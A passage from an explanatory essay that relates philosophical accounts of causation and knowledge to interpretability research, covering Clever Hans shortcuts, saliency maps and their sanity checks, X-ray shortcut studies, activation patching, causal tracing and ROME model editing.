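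Holding variables fixed can also count something as a cause when many people would say it isn't one. In another of Hitchcock's cases, an assistant bodyguard who wants a promotion puts an antidote in the coffee. A friend then adds poison, only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Many people, though not all, disagree, because the assistant's own action brought on the threat. Similarly, a network could contain a component that adds 4 to the score and so triggers a later component that subtracts 4. Ablating the earlier component alone would leave the score unchanged. Ablating it while holding the later one at −4 would turn "Paris" into "Rome", and the experimenter might report that the answer depended on a component whose effect the network always cancels.

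In preemption, one event causes the effect and another that would otherwise have caused it does not. *Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer, 2003) uses "overdetermination" for cases in which several causes are present, each would have been enough without the others, and none has a better claim than the rest, as when two rocks hit a window at the same instant. For a network, Mueller imagines a unit that predicts country names and receives input from one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms. If either input is enough to bring the unit near its maximum activation, removing one of them hardly changes that activation.

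Holding the other component at its actual value doesn't help here, because that value hides the effect. We have to switch it off as well. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition permits this, so it counts each component as a cause. Halpern's 2015 revision only permits holding components at their actual values, and it counts the two components together as the cause. Schaffer argues that each overdetermining event is a cause by itself, because each rock has an unbroken path to the window and it would be a mystery how the pair could break the glass if neither rock did. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and noted that when several components push the same way, their effects usually add up, so removing one still has a visible effect.

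### What the methods pick up

Ablation measures dependence, so besides missing A, it can show a large effect for a component that adds nothing to the score. Suppose that a component Q subtracts 5 from the score unless another component, P, suppresses it. P might only detect that the prompt is in English. Ablating P lowers the score from 2 to −3, and the answer becomes "Rome". This is double prevention, as with Billy's shot. The answer depends on P, even though P carries no information about where the tower is.

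Patching also measures dependence, but the result varies with the direction of the patch. If we copy A's value from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, B becomes active and the answer stays the same. If we copy A's value from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, the score rises from −1 to 2 and the answer becomes "Paris". Copying B's value in the same direction changes nothing, because B was inactive in the Eiffel Tower run. Patching in the second direction therefore identifies the route that produced the answer. It would fail for a component that works only in combination with another, if the other is inactive in the Colosseum run. Mueller recommends both ablating active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones. In this network, however, injecting a value of 3 into B would also produce "Paris", even though B did not contribute to the original answer.

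Direct logit attribution comes closer to measuring production. It starts from what each component actually wrote to the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each term adds to the logit difference. (Most transformers rescale the stream before the final step, so the researcher has to hold the scale at its actual value.) In the example, this method would give 3 for A and 0 for both B and P, as a record of production should.

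However, it records only the last step. If an attention head carries "Eiffel" to the final token and a later MLP layer turns that into "Paris", it attributes the answer entirely to the MLP layer. Tracing the path further back requires a rule for dividing an MLP layer's output among its inputs, and since the output is not a simple sum of the inputs, no single rule is obviously right. Some philosophers define causation as the transfer of a conserved quantity, such as energy. Mueller asks what the equivalent might be in a transformer but leaves the question open.

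A contribution is not always production, either. The cow shape's contribution of 1 would appear in such a record, although by Hall's definition the grass alone produced the answer. Whether an input counts as a producer also depends on the level of description. Hall describes a unit that fires only when two inputs, c and d, both fire. If the unit is treated as one component, both inputs help to produce its firing. Inside the unit, however, d only blocks a signal that would have blocked c. A researcher who studies whole layers may therefore find production where one who studies single neurons finds double prevention.

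### Chains that do not add up

Mueller also warns that when one event depends on a second, and the second depends on a third, the first may not depend on the third. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives, the ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, because if there had been no boulder, the hiker would have lived without ducking.

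Mueller expects such failures to be common in networks, where a component can usually affect a later one in many ways. Chaining dependences would be safer if the intermediate step were a bottleneck that all the information must pass through. The whole residual stream after a layer is such a bottleneck, but it is too large and mixed to interpret.

The problem affects what researchers find. Marks and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list, using sparse autoencoders to break activations down into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable pattern. They found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no earlier features that explained it, because their method kept only features that affected the final answer. Mueller repeated the analysis to explain that feature's activation instead of the final answer.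 Features in layer 0 responded to particular numbers, features in layer 1 to runs of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 to increasing runs. A similar chain of features tracked the commas between numbers. The results suggested that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to numbers and is less general than it had seemed.

By tracing local causes, the new analysis also found features that respond to numbered citations, which may reflect only the texts Mueller happened to use. An explanation that included every local cause would soon be too long to understand.

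The distinction matters for knowledge because several causal links separate a fact in the training text from a model's answer. Researchers might show by separate interventions that the weights depend on the text, the internal state on the weights, and the answer on the state, but it would not follow that the answer depends on the text. To show that, they would have to change the text and see whether the answer changes. Production is transitive on Hall's account, so evidence for each link would support the whole chain, but researchers would have to show that each link is a case of production, which is harder than showing dependence.

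### Lava with a backup

Hall mentions causal theories of knowledge but does not say whether they need production or dependence. In his view, an electron's persistence through time requires that its earlier stages help to produce its later ones, while a rational decision requires considering what depends on the choice. Goldman's unbroken chain from fact to belief seems to be production, and Nozick's sensitivity condition is a kind of dependence.

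The original lava cases don't distinguish the two meanings of "cause", because the traveller's belief has both causal relations to the eruption when the lava is genuine and neither when it is planted.

Suppose instead that the original lava is still there, but a hotel owner had planned to plant some if he found the slopes bare. He saw the lava and planted none. The eruption produced the traveller's belief in the ordinary way, but the belief does not depend on the eruption, because without the eruption the owner's planted lava would have convinced the traveller. If knowledge requires dependence, the traveller doesn't know that the mountain erupted.

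That is hard to accept, since the hotel owner did nothing. Schaffer recounts two cases from Louis Loeb that support the same conclusion. In one, someone recalls an acquaintance's name just as a friend whispers it. In the other, someone infers that the dog must be outside just as he sees it through the window. Loeb and Schaffer agree that the first person still remembers and the second still infers, although neither belief depends on the memory or the inference. Goldman's theory relies on memory and inference, so these cases are the best argument that it needs the production sense of "cause".

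A defender of dependence could reply that the traveller is like Henry among the fake barns, who would have believed the same thing in front of a fake. This will persuade only people who think Henry doesn't know he is seeing a barn. Nozick gave a subtler answer in his 1981 book, holding fixed the method by which a person came to believe something. But the traveller would use the same method on either lava, unless "the same method" includes the actual path from the eruption to his eyes, in which case the condition includes a good deal of production.

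A belief can also depend on a fact without being knowledge. Suppose that somebody removed the original lava and a stranger later planted more. Long before, the eruption had buried a village whose people would have driven the stranger away. Without the eruption, the village would have survived, the stranger would not have planted the lava, and the traveller would not have formed his belief. His belief therefore depends on the eruption, but the connection is double prevention, and it seems clear that he doesn't know the volcano erupted.

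The best argument for dependence is that production does not always determine which feature of a cause mattered. Schaffer describes someone who paints a rock purple before somebody else throws it through a window. An unbroken process leads from the painting to the broken glass, but the colour was irrelevant. Schaffer excludes the painting because that process would have happened without it. This is a test of dependence, but it requires the process that actually led to the effect to depend on the cause. The effect itself does not have to depend on it, because a backup cause could have produced the same effect.

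Proxies raise the same problem as the purple paint, so a causal condition on knowledge probably needs both relations. The fact must help to produce the answer, and the feature that makes the answer true must make a difference to the process that produced it. A new classifier could have two routes to the answer "cow", with cow shape driving route A and grass driving route B, which acts only when A is inactive. Shown a cow on grass, it would answer "cow" through A. Shown an empty meadow, it would also answer "cow", but through B. Swapping the photographs would suggest that it is no better than the classifier that relied on grass. But if we held B at 0 and then removed the cow shape, the answer would change. The correct answer therefore depended on the cow, while the error in the meadow came from a different route. Goldman drew this distinction in 1976 with the dachshund and the wolf.

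To run this test on a real network, an experimenter has to find the backups before holding them fixed. GPT-3's attention heads alone form more than 42 million pairs, so testing every combination is infeasible. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which keeps the component with the largest effect, then looks for the one that adds most to it, and so on. This search can still miss two components that matter only together, because neither shows any effect when tested alone.

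## Heat maps and edited inputs: catching models that use the wrong cue

Experimenters can learn a good deal about why a system gave a particular answer by changing its inputs and leaving its internals alone. Psychologists had to work this way with a horse long before anyone tried it on a neural network. In the early 1900s a German horse called Hans became famous for tapping out the answers to sums with his forefoot. He also seemed to read, know the calendar and name musical notes. His owner, Mr von Osten, was giving him cues without knowing it.

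### The horse that could add

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing these abilities one at a time. He began by changing what the questioner knew. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated the question with the answer known. The other tests followed the same plan.

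| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% right (42 tests) | 8% right (49 tests) |
| Picking out a named word on a placard | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst next changed what the horse could see by fitting Hans with large blinders and standing to one side. Hans answered correctly in two of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he certainly could.

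Earlier tests, with blinders that were too small, had been much less clear. Hans kept trying hard to look around them, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted such tests as ones in which the horse couldn't see, and by that count Hans was right more than half the time without seeing anyone.

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number von Osten's head jerked upwards, too little for most onlookers to notice, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made the same movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave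 similar results. Hans had already failed when the cue was removed, and now Pfungst could make him give a chosen wrong answer by mistiming it.

Hans is a harder case for causal theories of knowledge than he first appears. When the questioner could see the card, the number on it caused the questioner's thought, the thought caused the head movement, and the movement made Hans stop tapping, so the fact did cause his answer. If the card had shown a 6 instead of an 8, Hans would have tapped six times, so his answers even met Nozick's sensitivity condition.

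Hans had no internal state that stood for the number. The state that determined his answer was closer to "stop now" than to "eight". Pfungst's evidence came from signals to stop that he gave slightly late. If Hans had already raised his foot for another tap, he drew it back in mid-air, and onlookers thought he had changed his mind. If the signal came later still, he tapped once too often. Pfungst concluded that Hans never knew in advance which tap would be the last.

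### How to compute a heat map

Machine-learning researchers now call it a Clever Hans effect when a model solves a task by using a cue that nobody intended. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the term back to the horse. Pfungst had only a few questioners to watch, but a photograph can have hundreds of thousands of pixels, and the cue might be in any of them. Researchers narrow the search with attribution maps, also called saliency maps or heat maps. These maps give each pixel a number that is supposed to measure its importance to one answer, and show the numbers as colours.

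The simplest map uses the gradient. If S is the model's score for an answer such as "horse", and xᵢ is the value of pixel i, the pixel's number is

Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

A gradient map shows how quickly the score changes when each pixel changes by a tiny amount, which may differ from what produced the score. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a network that plays the video game Breakout. The network's gradient map highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself, because the scores would have changed most if the ball had been somewhere nearby.

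They therefore used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides up the score itself. LRP starts from the output and works back through the network one layer at a time. If a unit j has relevance Rⱼ, each unit i that feeds into it receives a share in proportion to zᵢⱼ, its contribution to j's activation:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

For example, a unit with a relevance of 6 that received contributions of 1 and 2 passes back relevances of 2 and 4. The rule conserves total relevance at each step, so the pixels' relevances add up to the original score.

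LRP resembles direct logit attribution carried all the way back to the input, and it shares the problem that a contribution can be defined in several ways. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different definitions for different models and layers. Both kinds of map are computed from a single picture and the network's weights, without changing the picture to check whether the answer changes.

### A tag in the corner

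Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that passes a statistical summary of small patches of a picture to a simple linear classifier. They scored almost the same on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier. Average precision is a standard measure on which 100% is perfect.

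The maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the Fisher vector classifier often centred on the lower left corner, where some pictures carried a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags. Presumably a single source had supplied many of the horse pictures, in which case the tag and the horse had a common cause, as in Goldman's Pattern 2.

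Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's answer and heat map stayed the same. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in it, but found one after they added the tag.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) sorts heat maps into groups, since reading a whole collection one by one would take too long. It shrinks the maps for one class to the same size and links each map to those most like it. If W is the table of links and D records how many links each map has, the matrix L = D − W has one eigenvalue of zero for every completely separate group. Real groups overlap a little, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a sudden jump. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy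 found four groups of maps. One centred on the horse and rider, two on the tag (in upright and in wide pictures), and one on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. Somebody still had to look at the groups to see which cues were suspect.

The first group matters for whether the classifier ever knew that it was looking at a horse. When an image had no tag, the classifier may have been right because of the horse. A verdict of "right for the wrong reason" therefore applies to one answer at a time, much as Oscar can mistake a wolf for a dog and still know that a dachshund is a dog.

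SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound model. One group of its aeroplane heat maps followed the border of the picture. The network only accepts square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the edge pixels, which usually produced plain blue strips around aeroplanes. They had missed the problem when they looked through the maps for all 20 classes by eye. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed considerably.

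### The margins of an X-ray

In 2020 several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of infected patients, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis exactly. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

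DeGrave and colleagues made their maps with a method that extends Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients compares the picture x with a baseline picture x′ and adds up the gradients along the way from one to the other:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the baseline gradually turns into the picture. Because the choice of baseline can affect the map, DeGrave and colleagues averaged the result over many baselines taken from the X-rays without COVID-19.

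Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should, but many also highlighted the laterality markers (letters that show which side of the body is which), the image edges or the diaphragm. To look for suspect cues in a second way, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and the reverse. These networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but they also frequently added or removed markers.

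They then tested the suspected cues by editing X-rays. They swapped the markers of one positive and one negative X-ray and measured the change in the model's log odds of COVID-19, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the disease to the probability of its absence. The log odds fell by 5.63 for the positive X-ray and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the upper corners, where shoulders tended to be in the positive images, and the log odds rose by 6.57.

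Cutting and pasting can itself disturb a network, so the researchers also swapped or moved 1,000 random patches of the same size in each case. No random patch lowered the positive X-ray's score by more than the marker did. The reported p-values imply that four patches in 1,000 raised the negative X-ray's score by more, and that four had a larger effect than the shoulders. The cues were clearly important in these pictures. However, the experiments cover only a handful of X-rays, and a change in log odds does not in itself show that the diagnosis changed.

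Even testing a network at a new hospital may not reveal that it relies on a proxy. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) in images from both datasets. A network could predict COVID-19 from such features in several hospitals without using any information from the lungs. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

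Some medical proxies have a better causal connection to the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) discusses classifiers that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it. The collapse led to the drain, which appears in the X-ray, just as the eruption led to the lava. A person who understood what drains are for could learn from one that the lung had collapsed. The classifier would still be of little use for patients whose doctors had not yet found the problem, and it performs worse when the test excludes X-rays with drains. So a cue can be wrong for the medical purpose even when the answer based on it isn't true by luck. Which of the two faults a model has depends on how the cue came to accompany the disease, which a heat map doesn't show.

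### Maps that survive the loss of the model

The maps in these studies led researchers to real faults, but a map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and recomputed the maps at each step. A map that explains what the network has learned should become unrecognizable as the weights are replaced.

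Gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values scrambled almost immediately. The method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the picture and the baseline, so the map retains parts of the picture.

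In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks to memorise them. These networks learned nothing that applied to new pictures, yet some of their maps for handwritten digits still traced the digit neatly. An edge detector, which marks outlines without using a trained model, also produced pictures much like some of the maps.

In certain simple networks, one version of LRP gives exactly the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input, which kept the picture's structure in the same tests. This gives some reason for caution about LRP. Researchers still use the check. For instance, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applies it to a newer type of image model and reports that randomising the weights changes its maps considerably.

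The maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) passed the check, which shows that they depend on the network's weights but not that a person could use them to find an unsuspected cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether people could use maps this way. They trained networks on X-rays and on photographs of dogs after adding an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had put in other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time.

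When the researchers knew what to look for, the maps revealed the tag and the stripes but were less effective with the blur. When the pictures didn't contain the cue, the maps didn't conclusively distinguish networks that relied on it from normal ones. The maps could also highlight a cue that the network ignored.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. No type of explanation helped the people they had not warned about possible cues. Among those they had warned, only one method helped, and only when the cue was visible. That method measures how strongly the classifier's answer responds to a concept the user names in advance, so the user must already suspect a particular cue.

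*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and reaches a milder conclusion, that some of them may reveal cues the user doesn't know about. The blue strips around the aeroplanes were one such cue, although finding them took a whole collection of maps. Some cues are hard to show on a heat map because they have no location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the overall sharpness and contrast of the images differ between infected and uninfected patients.

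### Different models with the same map

There is also a mathematical limit on what some maps can establish. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves it for methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the numbers in its map add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. It is linear if the map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Whatever map such a method produces, the model could still respond in almost any way to small changes in a given feature. Two models can therefore have the same map even though raising the feature raises one model's score and lowers the other's, and someone who has only the map can do no better than guess which model it came from.

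In an invented example, three classifiers each take two yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 or 0, for whether a picture shows a horse and whether it carries a tag. They answer "horse" when their score is above 0.7. All three give a tagged horse a score of 1 and an empty picture a score of 0. With the empty picture as the baseline, Integrated Gradients divides the tagged horse's score equally between horse and tag for all three classifiers.

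| Score | Share for horse | Share for tag | Score without the tag | Answer without the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, h + t) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | horse |
| (h + t)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | not a horse |
| max(0, h + t − 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | not a horse |

In the first classifier, either the horse or the tag is enough to produce the answer, so removing the tag makes no difference. The third classifier needs both. You can't tell these cases apart from the heat map, but you can by deleting the tag and running the classifier again.

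*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of another limit. No method of ranking correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Roughly, it cannot reflect what each model uses, give the same order for equally good models and also rank every pair of features (a different sense of "complete" from the earlier one). The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use correlated features differently, as the two horse classifiers did.

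This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a model to learn which features matter in the world. It matters less for deciding whether a particular model knows something, because then the map only has to be faithful to that model. If another model with the same accuracy relies on different features, the two should have different maps.

### Using a map to choose an edit

The best defence of heat maps is that they help researchers choose which cue to test, and an experiment then shows whether the model uses it. Lapuschkin and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues both worked this way. Pfungst did much the same when he watched von Osten's head and then moved his own. If heat maps are used this way, a false alarm wastes one experiment, and it does not matter that different models can share a map. A cue that the map misses is a bigger problem, because nobody will think to edit it.

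The approach also suits models that learn without labels, which often have no accuracy score that could reveal a problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examines such models with methods built on LRP and finds that reliance on the wrong cues is widespread. Developers build many other systems on top of these models, and those systems can inherit the fault.

An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), looked at models that flag unusual images, such as pictures of damaged products. It compared the pixels highlighted in heat maps with the places that people had marked as abnormal, and found that every model was sometimes right for the wrong reason. This comparison assumes that the heat maps correctly show what the models used, so it is weaker evidence than a test in which someone edits the picture.

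### What an edited picture shows about the model's reasons

Editing a picture can test a model's answer against Nozick's two conditions. If someone removes the tag from a horse picture, the answer "horse" is still true, and a model that meets the adherence condition should still give it. If someone instead erases the horse and leaves the tag, "horse" becomes false, and a model whose answer is sensitive should stop giving it. The tagged sports car comes close to this second test. Separating the horse from the tag shows which one the classifier was using.

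An edit that doesn't change the network's answer is harder to interpret. The network still recognised the horse after Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, but it could have had a backup route that responds to the tag alone. Pasting the tag onto a picture without a horse would test for that. If the network answered "horse" there too, no edit to the original picture could show which route had produced the original answer.

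Editing the input also doesn't show how a network gets from the cue to the answer. One X-ray network might combine the markers, the shoulders and the image edges into a single internal state meaning "this image came from the first source" and base its diagnosis on that, while in another each cue might affect the diagnosis separately. Swapping the markers could shift both networks' scores by the same amount. To tell the networks apart, an experimenter would have to change the internal state without changing the X-ray.

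Editing the input reveals even less for a question like "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", because replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the question as well as the answer.

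## Activation patching and the recall of facts

Activation patching avoids this difficulty because the experimenter can leave the question unchanged and change a single internal state. If the answer then changes, the effect must have passed through that state. Researchers have used the method to look for where a language model recalls a fact.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The measurements come from causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. In an example from Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Aspirin is a mediator, which means that it lies on a path from the treatment to the outcome. Let Y(x, z) be the outcome when the treatment is x and somebody holds the mediator at z, and let z(x) be the value that the mediator takes by itself under treatment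 x. If the treatment changes from x to x′, then

Total effect = Y(x′, z(x′)) − Y(x, z(x))

Direct effect = Y(x′, z(x)) − Y(x, z(x))

Indirect effect = Y(x, z(x′)) − Y(x, z(x))

The direct effect is what the drug would do if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The indirect effect is what would happen if patients went without the drug but took as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. Doctors can't observe either effect in a particular patient. In a network, the treatment is the prompt and the mediator is an activation, so an experimenter can run every combination of the two.

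Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this analysis to large language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They studied gender stereotypes, mainly in GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "The nurse said that", the model continued with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time, a "he"-to-"she" ratio of 0.14. For "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect is the change in the ratio divided by the starting ratio, which is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure an indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" and gave one component the activation it has for "man". In a similar experiment on pronouns, changing 10 well-chosen attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all 144.

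If the nurse in a story is a woman, "she" is correct, but the network predicts it from her job, a proxy for her gender, much as a model might predict "Italy" from the surname Rossi. The method can therefore trace the use of a cue as easily as the recall of a fact.

Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. In the invented network with a backup route, changing the prompt from the Colosseum to the Eiffel Tower raises the score by 3, which is the total effect. Copying only A's value from the Eiffel Tower run also raises the score by 3, so the indirect effect through A is 3. The direct effect is 3 as well, because the backup takes over when A stays at its Colosseum value. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects did roughly add up to the total in their experiments, which they call surprising for a non-linear system. Without such a check, an indirect effect can't safely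 be read as a component's share of the total.

### Tracing one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) adapted this analysis to facts and called the method causal tracing. It uses the three runs of activation patching, with random noise in place of a second landmark. One of their examples is the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle.

The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". For this prompt, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the probability of "Seattle" was 92.3%.

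In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise only to the starting vectors of the tokens that name the subject ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le"). The input still indicates that the answer should be a city, but it has lost most of the information about which object the prompt concerns. The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.1%.

In the third run, the noise stays, but the experimenter restores one state of the residual stream, for example the one at "le" after layer 15, to its value from the clean run. If P is the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, P* its probability in the corrupted run and P*ᵣ its probability after the restoration, then

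Total effect = P − P*

Indirect effect = P*ᵣ − P*

Here, x in the general formulas is the noisy prompt and x′ is the clean one. The experimenter repeats the third run for every token and layer, which produces a grid of indirect effects.

Meng and colleagues applied activation patching to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. They added noise three times as large as the usual spread of the starting vectors and repeated each corruption ten times. The average probability of the correct answer was 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state had a large effect in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising, since the network's answer is computed from there. The other was the last token of the subject's name,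 where the average effect reached 8.7 points at layer 15, nearly half of the total.

They then restored the MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer of either kind had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the name, the MLP layers had an effect of up to 6.6 points and the attention layers only 1.6.

A further experiment tested whether the MLP layers are necessary there. The researchers restored a state in an early layer, but held the outputs of the later MLP layers at the same token to their values from the corrupted run. With those layers frozen, the early state lost its effect, but states in higher layers kept theirs. This suggests that early states only identify what the prompt is about, and that the middle MLP layers add information needed for the answer. Meng and colleagues propose that these layers take in a representation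 of the subject and add memorised properties of it to the stream, and that attention heads later carry the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

The peak at "le" can't mean that the state there is an answer to this particular question, because each token only receives information from itself and earlier tokens. The state is exactly the same when the prompt goes on to ask for the tower's height or its architect instead of its city. It might include the fact that the tower is in Seattle, along with many other facts.

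### Whether the location predicts where an edit works

If a middle MLP layer stores the fact, changing that layer's weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They treat part of an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key k, the vector by which the layer represents a subject, into a value, the vector that the layer adds to the stream. If W is the matrix that does this, and v is a value that would lead the model to a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, the edited matrix is

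Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys the layer computes for ordinary text, and the formula uses it to disturb other memories as little as possible.

After the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he often collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, the same mistake it had made before the edit. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, close to where the traces had peaked, and the researchers took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

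Earlier work had compared averages across facts, but Hase and colleagues asked whether the location of a particular fact predicts where an edit of that fact will work. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and many of the traces peaked outside the layers that editing methods usually change. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at several layers, and scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits worked slightly less well for facts with larger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

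The measure may partly explain this. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues obtained similar results when they measured whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left facts about similar subjects unchanged, and again with GPT-2 XL and with a second set of facts.

They also changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. They tried erasing the fact, strengthening it, replacing it with the answer the model gave under noise, and training the model to give the true answer even when noise obscured the subject. Tracing results were noticeably related to editing success only in the last task, and even there they explained only about 3% more of the variation.

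Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override information the model accumulates at others. Like the injection into the idle backup route B, a successful edit shows only that a change at that layer is enough to alter the answer. The original answer could still have come from elsewhere. They still think that tracing finds where the states of a running network carry factual information. They conclude that editing answers a different question, so a successful edit is not independent support for a trace.

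### Noise or another landmark

The result of a causal trace depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding random noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched GPT-2 XL's MLP layers, five at a time, at the last token of the subject's name. With noise, they found the clear peak around layer 16 that Meng and colleagues had reported. Across different numbers of patched layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

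Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts a network into states that ordinary text would not produce, so that its components stop working as they usually do. Their evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". A head in the first layer detects that "John" has occurred before, which helps the model choose the other name. Noise largely removed this behaviour, and on some measures the head appeared to harm the model's performance. They do not claim that noise always exaggerates, and on some arithmetic problems swapping gave the sharper peak.

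The two corruptions may also give different results because they remove different information. Noise removes nearly everything about the subject, including that it is a famous landmark in Europe, and restoring any of this could make "Paris" more likely. A swap with the Colosseum preserves those facts, so it better tests whether a state carries information about the city, provided that the two subjects differ in little else.

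Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping subjects and measuring the logit difference. Measuring probability can miss components that work against the correct answer, because the answer's probability in a corrupted run may already be close to zero and so can't fall much further.

### Answers that add up from several parts

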